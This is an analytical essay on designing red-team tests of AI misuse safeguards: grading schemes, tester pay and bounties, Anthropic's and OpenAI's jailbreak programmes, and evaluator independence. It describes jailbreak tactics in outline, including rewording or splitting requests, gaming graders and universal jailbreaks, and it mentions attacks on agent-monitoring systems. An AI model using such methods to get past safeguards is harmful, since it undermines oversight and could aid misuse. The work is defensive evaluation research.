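In Clymer and colleagues' scheme, testers may reword a request, split it up and collect useful pieces from any number of conversations. They submit those pieces to a grader, which scores them from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the pre-mitigation model's answer). Appendix C of the paper describes three ways to run this.

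Under the first option, testers don't know what the right answer looks like and receive a heavy penalty for each wrong submission. This is the most realistic option, because a novice who acts on wrong information also loses time. But it works only if testers don't already know the answers, and they may have seen the requests in an earlier round or found the answers to proxy requests online.

The second option also keeps the answer from testers, but it replaces the penalty with a limit of one submission per tester every five minutes. Clymer and colleagues use it in their main example and report that Anthropic did the same in a bounty programme. Testers see a score after each attempt, so they can discard bad answers easily, which a real attacker can't do. A tester could make up to 96 attempts in an eight-hour day. Like the first option, this one is unreliable if some testers already know the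 answers.

The third option is to tell testers the answer in advance. Of the three, it is the least likely to make safeguards look stronger than they are. A tester who knows the answer can spot the model's errors and press it on them, while an attacker might not notice them. If testers still fail with that advantage, the developer has better evidence that an attacker would fail too. Telling every tester the answer also means that it no longer matters whether some already knew it.

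Testers can cheat under this option by pasting the answer into a prompt and asking the model to repeat it, so the developer has to detect and forbid that. If the requests are real, the option also gives every tester dangerous information, so it is better suited to proxies. Clymer and colleagues warn that very conservative tests can "cry wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily. The developer needs to keep to whichever option it picks, because results under different options can't be compared directly.

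### Scoring the request and the answer separately

Cyber misuse is particularly hard to grade because defenders and attackers ask for many of the same things. A scan that a security team uses to find and close openings in its network may also help a criminal get in. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how Scale AI handles this problem. Scale sells red-team testing to AI developers, other companies and public bodies, so it has a commercial interest in presenting the problem as serious and its method as sound.

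Scale's graders score how harmful the request is before they read the model's response, because the same request looks innocent next to a harmless answer and malicious next to a dangerous one. They then score the answer by how much work it leaves undone. After a general explanation, an attacker must still write a program and choose a victim, but after a finished program only the choice of victim remains.

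The two scores together determine how serious the finding is. A working scanner is a medium finding if the user asked to check their own code, and a critical one if the user named a target. Graders consider the whole conversation because attackers may split a job into harmless-looking parts. Graders also ignore cover stories, such as a claim to be a professional tester. Refusing a legitimate request also counts as a failure, so a developer can't pass by making its model refuse everything.

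Scoring the request first makes the grading more consistent, but it could mislead in a misuse exercise. The testers are playing attackers, and a skilled attacker will leave out the victim's name. Scale's scheme might then rate the finding as less serious because the request was well disguised. For a fixed misuse goal, graders should probably use the score for the answer to decide whether the team succeeded. The score for the request would still help the developer see whether it contained any warning signs that the safeguards could have detected.

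In September 2026 Scale tested six models on 1,849 cyber misuse prompts. The worst, an open-weight model, gave harmful answers to 44 per cent of them. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16 per cent, and the best two under 1 per cent. Each prompt was a single message, and an AI judge decided only whether the response was a violation. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well the models would resist someone who kept trying, or of how well the two-score scheme works.

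### A goal for the invented developer

The invented developer could now write the following goal. The numbers are illustrative, and a real developer would have to justify its own.

| Item | What the developer writes before testing |
|---|---|
| Threat actor | A lone novice with little relevant experience, less than $30,000 and ordinary API access |
| Request set | 40 requests, ten from each of four stages, written by outside experts and hidden from the safeguards team |
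| Success threshold | One method gets at least 30 requests answered, including at least five from each stage. An answer counts if it is at least half as useful as the pre-mitigation model's |
| Grader | Two outside experts using a written scoring guide, with a third to settle disagreements. Testers don't know the answers and may submit once every five minutes |
| Time budget | Four testers with 100 hours each |
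| Stopping rule | The exercise ends when the team reaches the threshold or every tester has used their hours. The developer can't end it sooner |
| Decision | At 30 or more answers, no launch until new testers have failed to reach the same goal against improved safeguards. At 20 to 29, a further 100 hours of testing before any decision. Below 20, the launch may proceed, with a repeat test in three months |

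The trick that got one request answered on the first afternoon goes into the log and doesn't affect the verdict. The method that takes 30 hours to find gets 34 answers, nine of them incomplete. The graders compare each of those nine with the pre-mitigation model's answer, instead of having to decide in general terms whether it would help an attacker. The team reaches its goal if five or more of the nine are at least half as useful and the team has enough answers from each stage. Honest graders could still disagree about those five. The goal also allows each tester 100 hours but gives them no reason to work hard after the first ten.

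## Paying testers for success

A bored tester can make safeguards look strong, because a tester who gives up after ten hours files much the same report as one who fails after a hundred. The pay scheme therefore affects the test's result, as do the request set and the grader.

Clymer and colleagues give two reasons why a red team may not try hard enough. Its members may have a stake in the developer's success, such as shares, or they may get bored and stop looking for new attacks. Boredom affects honest outsiders too, since a jailbreaker may see little but refusals for days.

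Hourly pay can even penalise success. The invented developer's exercise ends when the team reaches its goal or uses up its hours, so a tester on an ordinary hourly contract who finds the method in the thirtieth hour loses 70 hours' wages by reporting it.

### Five ways to pay

| Scheme | What it rewards | What it neglects |
|---|---|---|
| Flat wage | Turning up, covering the whole request set, keeping good notes | Persistence once the known tricks have failed |
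| Wage plus bonus | Steady work, with a reason to go on | Persistence again, if the bonus is small beside the wage |
| Payment per success | Every request answered or weakness reported | Hard requests, if easy ones pay the same |
| First-finder prize | Speed, and one complete break | Partial results and everyone who comes second |
| Ranked contest | Beating the other entrants | Whether the best entry is any good |

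A flat wage suits exploration, where the developer wants people to look for problems in areas that may have none. It also attracts experts who can't afford to work for weeks on the chance of a prize.

Much of the appeal of paying per success is that it costs the developer almost nothing when the safeguards hold. The testers instead risk working for no pay, so those who suspect that the safeguards are good will work on something else. A pure bounty is therefore likely to attract less effort the stronger the safeguards look, which is a problem for a developer that wants evidence about strong safeguards.

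In a ranked contest somebody always wins, so entrants know that the organiser will pay out. But a poor attack can take the top prize if the others are worse. Entrants also have a reason to hide good ideas from one another, and those who fall far behind have little reason to continue. The security company Gray Swan's red-teaming Arena has $300,000 on offer in October 2026, but how much a tester can expect to earn depends on how many people enter and how the organisers divide the money.

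Clymer and colleagues combine two of these schemes in Appendix D of their paper. Their hypothetical developer hires contractors with a record of getting past safeguards and pays them a flat wage plus a bonus that rises with the risk their results reveal, so they earn more by getting more requests answered in less time. The developer also runs a public bounty that pays participants only for requests they get answered. The contractors provide steady effort, and the bounty brings in a wider range of people and methods.

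The developer also drops contractors who perform much worse than the others, which Clymer and colleagues expect to keep the rest motivated. This could backfire in a short exercise. If the only serious weakness takes 30 hours to find, a tester on course to find it will still look like a failure at hour 25, and a tester who fears dismissal may look for quick, small results instead. When the safeguards hold against everyone, all the scores are near zero and the ranking is mostly luck. It seems safer to drop people between exercises, after reading their notes as well as their scores.

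### What a single prize is worth

Suppose a developer offers $25,000 to the first person who finds a universal jailbreak and nothing to anyone else. A hundred equally skilled people enter, and there is a 50 per cent chance that at least one of them succeeds. The developer's expected payout is $12,500, or $125 per entrant. If each entrant works 40 hours, that is about $3 an hour, and at least 99 of the 100 will get nothing.

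Expected pay stays low even if every finder receives the full $25,000. If entrants succeed or fail independently and there is a 50 per cent chance that at least one succeeds, each has about a 0.7 per cent chance. Each can then expect about $173, or a little over $4 an hour. Expected pay is low mainly because success is unlikely, and competition between entrants lowers it only slightly.

Inviting fewer people has a larger effect on expected pay. With ten entrants and the same overall chance of success, each would earn an average of $1,250, or about $31 an hour. However, ten people would probably be less likely to succeed than a hundred.

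If every entrant works 40 hours, the developer gets 4,000 hours of work for an expected $12,500. If it spent the full $25,000 on wages, it could hire four testers for 100 hours each at $62.50 an hour. But people who work out the odds may put in far less than 40 hours or not enter at all. Those who stay may enjoy the work, want the credit, or believe they are better than the other entrants. Some of them will be better, and an expert with a one in five chance of winning expects $5,000, or $125 an hour. A single prize therefore works best when a few people know they have a real chance of winning.

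### Anthropic's bounty and public challenge

Anthropic has published the fullest accounts of paying outsiders to attack safeguards. The outsiders attacked its constitutional classifiers, which it trains on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first bounty.

Anthropic received 800 applications, invited 405 people through the bounty platform HackerOne, and estimates that 183 actively participated over two months. It asked them to find one method that would get a model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It paid up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions the method worked on. An answer counted if it scored at least half as well as the average answer from a model without safeguards. For most of the programme, testers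 could resubmit once after learning which answers had passed.

None of the 113 reports showed answers to all ten questions at that standard, though nine showed answers to more than six. One had seemed to succeed, but its author had benefited from a fault in the software around the classifiers that let through some text a classifier had flagged.

Anthropic paid out $95,000 in total. Nearly $3,000 of that went on surveys asking testers how long they had worked. Each response earned $50 whatever the answer, so nobody gained by exaggerating. The researchers combined the surveys with usage logs and estimated 4,720 hours of work, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The bounties therefore averaged about $20 an hour, with a range of $12 to $28 given that uncertainty. This is much more than the $3 an hour in the invented case, mainly because Anthropic paid for partial success.

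Paying for partial success also had a drawback, because many of the best reports owed their marks to weaknesses in the grading system. Testers reworded questions until they were nearly harmless, or drew out long answers that happened to match more of the grader's checklist. An answer also earned full credit with half the detail of an unprotected model's answer, so testers had no financial reason to seek more. Sharma and colleagues accept that testers might have found more powerful attacks with sufficient incentives. No report matched the unprotected model's detail on more than five questions.

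In February 2025 Anthropic put a classifier-protected model online for a week and invited anyone to try to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 participants passed at least one question and that they spent about 3,700 hours in total. Anthropic offered no prize until the third day, when it announced $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight questions and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

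Nobody passed all eight in the first five days. Four participants did so in the last two days, and Anthropic judged that one of them, a two-person team, had used a universal jailbreak. A second method was borderline. Anthropic paid both prizes and gave another $25,000 to the two other finishers, for a total of $55,000.

It's unclear how much the prizes contributed to this success, because the participants had also had several more days to learn how the system behaved, and an automatic grader gave them quicker feedback than a real attacker would get. Anthropic decided on the extra $25,000 after the challenge, so it can't have motivated anyone during it, but it may encourage people to enter the next one.

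### What followed at Anthropic

Both exercises have ended. The classifiers in the first bounty refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for a commercial product. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report later rounds in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, with top rewards of between $25,000 and $35,000. Testers tried to get the model to answer eight questions, and the researchers called an attack high-risk if six or more of the answers were at least half as good as the unprotected model's.

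| System under attack | Attempts | High-risk attacks | Attacks that got all eight answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One classifier reading both together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| A cheap classifier, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The four complete attacks on the first system took an average of 27 hours to find, by the testers' own reports, and the one on the second took 100. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system, and the single high-risk attack on it took 30 hours.

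Before testing the third system, Anthropic changed the pay to correct some earlier faults. It raised the top reward to $35,000 and paid more for universal attacks and less for partial ones. It also multiplied the reward by 1.05 for each additional answer with at least 75 per cent of the unprotected model's detail, which gave testers a reason to improve an answer after it had passed.

The change makes the systems harder to compare. Attacks that worked on only six or seven questions still counted as high-risk, but they may have earned less than before, so testers may have reported fewer of them. The number of high-risk attacks could then have fallen even if the safeguards had not improved. A higher top reward could also have attracted better testers and raised the number. At the same time, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and gave testers sample questions with their marking schemes.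 The final system's result is also based on only one attack, and at the third system's rate, fewer than two would have been expected in 198,000 attempts.

The bounty's participants found no universal jailbreaks for the third system, but expert red-teamers working outside the bounty found some, using automated tools and a lot of effort. A developer that had relied on the bounty alone would have overestimated its safeguards.

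Anthropic also gave testers free API credits, which were a form of pay, and some people seem to have used the programme for purposes other than red teaming. When Cunningham and colleagues counted attempts, they excluded users whose requests the classifiers had refused 5 per cent of the time or less.

### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI's bounties come closer to the single prize in the invented case. In July 2025, OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got ChatGPT agent to answer ten biology and chemistry questions, and $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answered with several prompts. OpenAI could also make smaller awards for partial success. In September, OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) kept the same prizes but also required that the prompt not set off moderation.

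OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which opened in April, cut the number of questions to five and tested the model only in the Codex Desktop app. It kept the $25,000 first prize but no longer listed a $10,000 second prize. On 9 July OpenAI (2026) turned this into a continuing private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000, for both GPT-5.5 and the newer GPT-5.6. Testing of GPT-5.5 was to end on 27 July.

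Entrants to all these programmes had to apply or be invited, which should mean fewer and more skilled competitors than in an open contest. OpenAI's announcements don't give the number of entrants, the hours they worked or any winners, so a prospective tester can't estimate what an entry is worth. OpenAI also didn't explain why it doubled the reward. Its safeguards may have become harder to beat, or too few skilled testers may have applied for the old reward.

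OpenAI also takes reports that fit no set challenge. On 25 March OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems that pose a meaningful risk of abuse or harm, even if they aren't security vulnerabilities in the usual sense. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*, its scope includes risks from AI agents. OpenAI's older security bounty had by then rewarded 409 vulnerabilities since April 2023. A standing offer like this suits discovery because it pays for problems nobody thought to list. It provides little evidence of how long the safeguards would hold, because OpenAI doesn't know how many people looked and found nothing.

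### Paying for novelty

Testers who are paid for success may keep using whatever worked last time. A developer could try to prevent this by paying more for unfamiliar attacks. *Testing Novelty Incentives in Human Red Teaming* (Rehse, Valet and Walter, 2025) reports two experiments that tested this idea. The researchers preregistered both, recording their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance. The paper is a working draft with missing tables. It gives the number of participants as "over 200" in one place and as 521 and 554 recruits in another.

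The researchers recruited people through Prolific, an online panel, and asked each to hold three chats with Mistral-7B, a small open model, and try to get it to write harassing messages. Software scored each reply for harassment from 0 to 1. It also scored novelty by converting the text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measuring the distance to the most similar earlier message.

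Every participant received a fixed fee and a bonus. The control group's bonus depended only on the harassment score. The other group's bonus depended on the harassment score multiplied by the novelty score, and the researchers showed these participants both scores.

The two experiments rewarded novelty differently. The novelty score ran from 0 to 1 in April 2025 and from 1 to 2 in July. A reply that scored 0.8 for harassment and fell halfway along the novelty scale would earn 80 per cent of the basic bonus in the control group in both experiments. In the novelty group, it would earn 40 per cent in April and 120 per cent in July. For the same reply, the novelty group could earn at most as much as the control group in April, and at least as much in July. If novelty pay had failed only because it was too low to make people try, the second experiment should have corrected that.

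The novelty group did worse in both. The researchers scored replies by multiplying harassment by novelty, then compared the groups' averages for each participant's highest-scoring replies. The control group scored higher, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted, and tests for a difference in that direction gave p-values of 0.025 and 0.037. The novelty group drew out less harassment, and its best replies were only slightly more novel, a difference that could be due to chance.

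Novelty pay still produced more novel harassment per euro in the first experiment, partly because the rules had made that group cheaper, but it produced less in the second. The groups didn't differ significantly in how many messages they sent in either experiment, so low effort probably isn't the explanation. Rehse and colleagues think participants struggled to pursue two aims at once. Many already found it hard to get any harassment out of the model.

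The novelty group's results improved once the researchers discarded replies with very little harassment. Among the rest, the replies it drew from the model were consistently more novel, and at some cut-offs the group also did better on the combined score. Its members' prompts were slightly more varied too, though the model's replies were not consistently more varied.

The testers were crowdworkers who each had about half an hour to get an old model to produce insults. They earned an average of £6.41 an hour in the first experiment and £9.79 in the second. The results are a weak guide to how experts would respond over a hundred hours, but they suggest that a developer should pay for novelty only when a finding is serious enough to matter. Rehse and colleagues also suggest separating the two aims by having testers first look for new areas and then attack them.

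### Hoarding, duplicates and easy targets

A tester who is paid for success may withhold a jailbreak in the hope of a higher reward. Because OpenAI raised its reward, someone who found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in June could have claimed $50,000 instead of $25,000 by waiting until 9 July. A first-finder rule makes waiting risky, because somebody else may report first, but the risk is small when there are few competitors. Developers can also search the logs of an exercise for successful attacks that nobody reported, since testers use the developers' machines.

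Cutting the reward for partial attacks, as Anthropic did, gives testers another reason to wait before reporting, since an attack that works on five questions may be worth much more once it works on eight. A developer that cares mainly about universal jailbreaks may accept this delay, but one that wants early warning should pay something for partial attacks.

Duplicates are a problem for any scheme that pays per finding. If ten people report the same weakness, paying all of them in full is wasteful, while paying only the first may drive the other nine away. But duplicates are useful evidence, because a weakness that ten people find independently is probably easy for an attacker to find too. A small fee for each independent duplicate would buy that information, provided the fee is too small to tempt friends to share a method and claim it separately.

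Equal pay for every question steers testers to the easy ones. In Anthropic's first bounty, over 30 reports succeeded on the easiest question and only four on the hardest. A developer can pay more for hard questions, but it has to guess beforehand which ones will be hard. A simpler option is to require some success at every stage of the route to harm.

### Competing with black markets and reputation

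A jailbreak that is worth $25,000 to the AI's developer may be worth more to a criminal. Clymer and colleagues argue that the developer doesn't need to outbid everyone. In their example, the developer buys jailbreaks on black markets whenever the price falls below what a novice might spend, so that novices can't get cheap ones. By this reasoning, a $50,000 reward is more than enough against a novice with less than $30,000, but a $25,000 reward may not be enough.

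A bounty can struggle to compete with criminal buyers because a seller can sell the same jailbreak many times. A hundred buyers at $1,000 each would bring in $100,000, and all of them could be novices. However, most people who enter a bounty probably don't want to deal with criminals, and a jailbreak loses its value once the developer finds and fixes the weakness. Buying from criminals also gives them a reason to produce more. A bounty is therefore likely to work better on people who are undecided about reporting than on those who already sell jailbreaks.

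Developers still have to pay for the tedious parts of testing, though some people doubt that money matters much because jailbreakers already work for reputation. Anthropic's public challenge partly supports that doubt, since people started attacking the system before there was a prize, and 13,960 tried it over the week. But most of them achieved little, and nobody passed all eight questions until after prizes were offered. Testers also need to be able to discuss their work to gain a reputation from it. Anthropic named its winners, but OpenAI's terms put prompts and findings under a non-disclosure agreement. Even when testers can take public credit, they are likely to get more of it for a spectacular jailbreak than for patiently checking 40 requests.

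### Pay for the invented exercise

A wage plus a large bonus best suits the invented developer, which has four testers and a fixed goal of 30 answers. The wage pays for the dull hours, and the bonus gives testers a reason to keep trying after the known tricks fail. The numbers are illustrative.

The developer pays each tester $80 an hour, or $8,000 for the full 100 hours. Everyone receives the full $8,000 even if the team reaches its goal early, so nobody loses wages by succeeding. The team also earns a bonus of $10,000 if one method gets 20 requests answered, rising to $40,000 if it meets the full goal. Half the bonus goes to the tester who found the method, and the other three split the rest, which gives them a reason to share promising leads. The developer pays at most $72,000 in total.

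A tester who thinks the team has a 50 per cent chance of meeting the goal, and who is as likely as anyone else to find the method, expects $5,000 from the full bonus. That adds $50 an hour to the wage, compared with $3 an hour for each of the hundred entrants competing for the single prize.

If the first team gets 20 to 29 answers, the developer adds 100 hours of testing and gives them to new testers, so that the first team can't earn more wages by holding answers back. It pays nothing extra for novelty, since this exercise is a measurement, and it keeps pay the same in the repeat test three months later so that it can compare the results. After launch, it offers a standing bounty of $35,000 for a universal jailbreak, which is more than its novice could spend.

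With this pay, one of the testers keeps going and finds the weakness in the thirtieth hour. If the graders reject the nine incomplete answers, the team's bonus is $10,000. If they accept at least five and the team has enough answers from each stage, the bonus is $40,000 and the developer can't launch. The graders' decision on a few incomplete answers can now change the testers' bonus by $30,000 and delay the developer's launch.

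## Choosing testers who are independent

A red team can prove that its jailbreak works, but it takes judgement to decide which harms to test, whether an incomplete answer counts, when to stop looking and what to tell the public. People who would lose by a bad result may bias all of these decisions towards a good one without noticing.

### Six ties to the developer

A tester can depend on a developer in at least six ways. The developer may employ the tester, or the tester may own shares in the developer or hope for more work from it. The developer usually also controls the tester's access to the model, the scope of the exercise and what the tester may publish. An outside contractor may have all of these ties except employment.

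Suppose the hypothetical developer hires its four testers through a contracting firm. If the firm hopes for three more exercises that year, at $32,000 each in wages, that future work is worth $96,000, more than twice the full bonus of $40,000. The firm therefore has good reason not to upset the developer, even if every tester it sends wants to win.

An evaluator can have several ties to the company it assesses. Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, meaning an outsider who works inside the company with access much like an employee's. Anthropic will fund the work directly, and it already runs a joint business group with Accenture, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other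 significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's own criteria seem similar, since Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that evaluators must not, for example, hold shares in the developer or receive funding from it. Readers of Faculty's findings will have to take these ties into account, though the ties don't show that Faculty will be lenient.

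Evaluators who take no money still need access to models. METR, a non-profit that assesses advanced models, accepts no payment for this work, but its *Featured Research* acknowledges that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided access and tokens, in effect free use of their models. Governments can also depend on developers for access. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* reported in 2024 that the institute got early access to both companies' models through voluntary agreements. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) adds that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats.

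A developer's control over the scope of testing is easy to overlook because the results don't show it. A developer that suspects its cyber safeguards are weak can commission a test of its biological safeguards instead. The testers may do excellent work and report honestly that the safeguards held, and the public may take this as evidence that the whole model is well protected.

The most open conflict has been over publication. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon said something similar. But according to unnamed sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, both companies were still seeking strict control over evaluators' publications on 5 October because they feared evaluators would reveal trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this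 did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. Reuters also saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

A consent clause can mislead the public even if every published report is accurate. If the safeguards hold in seven exercises out of ten and the developer lets the testers publish only those seven, readers see seven passes and no failures.

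### What insiders do better

Employees can attack a new version of a model on the day it is ready and tell the engineers that afternoon what broke. Outsiders usually see only a few versions, and often late. The AI Security Institute has called testing rigorously within tight pre-release timelines a key challenge. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024), the institute estimated that its most intensive tests, which include full expert red teaming, could take several weeks.

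Employees also know how the safeguards fit together. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks inside Anthropic attacking the systems that monitor its AI agents. METR said some of the weaknesses would have been "highly non-obvious" without specific technical knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026). An outsider with an ordinary account would probably have missed them.

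The case for secrecy is stronger in misuse testing than in most other kinds of testing, because a working jailbreak for questions about biological weapons is dangerous in itself and every extra person who knows it could leak it. Developers also have commercial secrets to protect, though they can use those as an excuse to keep embarrassing findings private.

Not all employees want the safeguards to pass. Professional red-teamers take pride in breaking things, and employees who own shares would lose money if the model contributed to a disaster. But the launch is near and certain, while a disaster is distant and may never happen, so the launch is likely to influence employees more.

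An inside team's greatest weakness is that its employer can ignore it, and its members can't easily tell anyone else. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. One also said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, which OpenAI disputed. If he is right, the dismissals may weaken outside testing too, because embedded evaluators rely on what staff tell them.

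### Comparing the candidates

| Testers | Skill | Knowledge of the system | Motive | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | Often high, and they can test every version | The best of any group | Pride in finding flaws, but also shares and launch dates | Very little |
| Paid contractors | Varies, though a firm can hire specialists | Whatever the developer shares | Fees, reputation and repeat business | Depends on the contract |
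| Government institutes | High for security threats | Whatever the developer shares | Public safety, and keeping the developer's cooperation | Some, subject to secrecy and agreements |
| Non-profit evaluators | High, but they have few staff | From API access to employee-like access | Their mission and reputation, and keeping access | From none without approval to no veto |
| The public | A few experts among many beginners | Little | Prizes, curiosity and credit | Depends on the bounty's terms |

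The AI Security Institute says that state-backed evaluators can bring national security information to their tests. This information is hard to buy, and it should help them imitate threat actors realistically. But in its first year the institute focused on systems likely to match or surpass the most advanced ones available, so a smaller developer may not be able to get its help.

Contractors can be open about their conflicts of interest. In Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), *AI Security Priorities*, three people from Irregular, a firm that sells red teaming to AI developers and governments, disclose that the paper's recommendations could expand the market for their services. Two of them founded the firm and hold equity in it. RAND, a research organisation, gave this disclosure to the peer reviewers and asked them to check whether the method or recommendations favoured the authors'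 interests. Red-team reports could be reviewed in the same way, since a reviewer who knows that the testers hope for another contract will look harder at a report that finds no problems.

Microsoft has formed an alliance of universities, researchers and regional experts to help with its red teaming (Siva Kumar, 2026, *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*).

Rival developers have plenty of skill and a commercial reason to find faults. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of each other's models. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* reports that Anthropic found some concerning behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially around misuse, while OpenAI found that the Claude 4 models did less well on jailbreaking tests than on some other tests. The risk is that each company may go easy on the other in the hope of similar treatment,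 though these two did publish criticisms of each other.

### Whether outsiders find what insiders miss

A good way to test how independence affects red-team results would be to give an inside team and an outside team the same safeguards, goal, access and hours, and publish both results. No developer or evaluator appears to have published such a comparison for misuse safeguards. The existing evidence is weaker, and most of it concerns other risks.

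METR found several previously unknown weaknesses during its three weeks at Anthropic. In October 2026 it published the results of a similar exercise at OpenAI, in which a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and also found a number of new weaknesses. These are the clearest cases of outsiders finding something insiders had missed. However, the systems they attacked were built to catch misbehaving AI agents rather than people misusing a model. METR also doesn't state in its summaries how many hours the companies' own staff had spent looking for weaknesses.

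Outsiders have also helped correct a developer's written argument. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI systems automating research, then issued an updated review that anticipated changes to the report. This shows that outside readers can be useful, but the reviewers were checking Anthropic's reasoning about a risk other than misuse, and they did not try to jailbreak a model.

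The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic included jailbreaks, but it isn't a fair comparison of insiders with outsiders. Each company ran its own tests on the other's models, and each relaxed some of the safeguards that surround its own models in normal use. The results therefore don't show what either company's red team had overlooked in the finished product.

Some of the benefit of hiring outside testers comes from testing the system a second time, so when they find new weaknesses, their independence may not be the reason. Suppose a system has ten weaknesses and any competent team has a 50 per cent chance of finding each one. An inside team finds about five, and the developer repairs them. An outside team then finds two or three of the remaining five, but a second inside team would have done just as well.

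A developer can learn more by having both teams attack the same version separately, before anyone repairs it. If the insiders find six weaknesses and the outsiders find five, with three on both lists, the outsiders have found half of what the insiders found. If they also found about half of all the weaknesses, there are about ten in total. The teams have found eight between them, so about two remain undiscovered. The true total is probably higher, because both teams are likely to find the easy ones. Even so, this estimate is more useful than two reports written months apart about different versions.

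Outside testers are therefore valuable more because they can report what they find than because they find more. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, says in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) that outside assessments may help confirm safety claims and add expertise, "where appropriate". That qualification lets developers decide when they need checking. Independence is also only one of the requirements, since a team of independent beginners would probably find less than a team of experts with a conflict of interest. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, lists independence alongside access, expertise and resources in its *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems*.

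### Separating payment from choice

Credit-rating agencies are the standard cautionary example of paid evaluators. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid these agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Agencies therefore had a reason to be generous, and investors relied on ratings that did not reflect the risk.

Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, propose a way to avoid repeating this with AI. It would work roughly as follows:

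1. A law obliges developers to pay an evaluation fee in advance.
2. An administrator collects the money in a separate fund. Developers and evaluators have no say in how it is run.
3. An oversight body decides which evaluators are qualified, and for which kinds of work.
4. The administrator chooses a qualified evaluator for each developer and pays it from the fund.

The proposal draws on working precedents. American public companies pay fees that support the board overseeing their auditors, and drug companies pay fees that fund the government's review of their products. Britain's financial regulator can appoint an outside reviewer and make the regulated firm pay. This last arrangement suggests that who chooses the evaluator matters more than who pays. Several of the paper's authors work for evaluation organisations, which might gain from compulsory fees, but the argument about credit ratings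 doesn't depend on their interests.

Setting up a fund by law would take time, and its administrator might assign testers who know little about jailbreaks. A voluntary fund would be quicker to set up. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that developers pool their money, with the Frontier Model Forum bringing the founding members together. But developers could stop contributing if they disliked the results, and the forum is their own organisation. Kalkar and colleagues raise a similar objection to the trust that pays for Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. Meta can't take back the $130 million it put in at the start, but the board needs more money from Meta to continue.

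*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says that an auditor's pay should not depend on the result, and the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluators, has set the same condition for embedded assessments. Paying a red team a bonus for breaking the safeguards violates this rule. Such a bonus runs against the developer's interest, so it won't produce false reassurance, but it could lead testers to exaggerate their findings.

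Different people should attack the model and judge the attacks. *Using Market Design to Improve Red Teaming of Generative AI Models*, an April 2024 policy brief by Rehse, Valet and Walter, separates the red-teamers, who attack the model, from the validators, who decide whether an attack succeeded and how serious it was. An organiser recruits both groups and supplies the infrastructure. Red-teamers can then earn more by succeeding, while validators and the organiser gain nothing from either verdict. In the brief, the developer still commissions and pays the organiser, so it could pick a sympathetic one unless somebody else makes the choice.

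### Shares, careers and the right to publish

Kalkar and colleagues favour a strict rule that would bar people from evaluating a developer if they or their close family own shares in it. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a milder rule, because many experts on advanced AI hold such shares. Lead auditors could own none directly, and everyone else would disclose theirs. In a red team, the strict rule seems sensible for the graders and the organiser, because their judgement decides the verdict. A tester with shares does less damage, since at worst the tester doesn't try hard and others on the team may still succeed.

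Kalkar and colleagues would also bar evaluators from selling repairs or advice to the companies they evaluate, as American law bars financial auditors from selling some services to the companies they audit. A red team could still explain how its attack worked, but it couldn't charge for fixing the problem. The repair work might be worth more than the test and would give the red team a reason to keep the client happy.

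Testers who work with the same people for years can become sympathetic to them, and some may hope for a job with the developer. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators between reviews and requiring a waiting period before they join a company they have assessed or one of its competitors. Nuclear regulators, bank supervisors and auditors have similar rules. Both measures reduce the number of available testers in a field with few experts. The team also loses knowledge of the system with each rotation, so replacing half of it each time may be a reasonable compromise.

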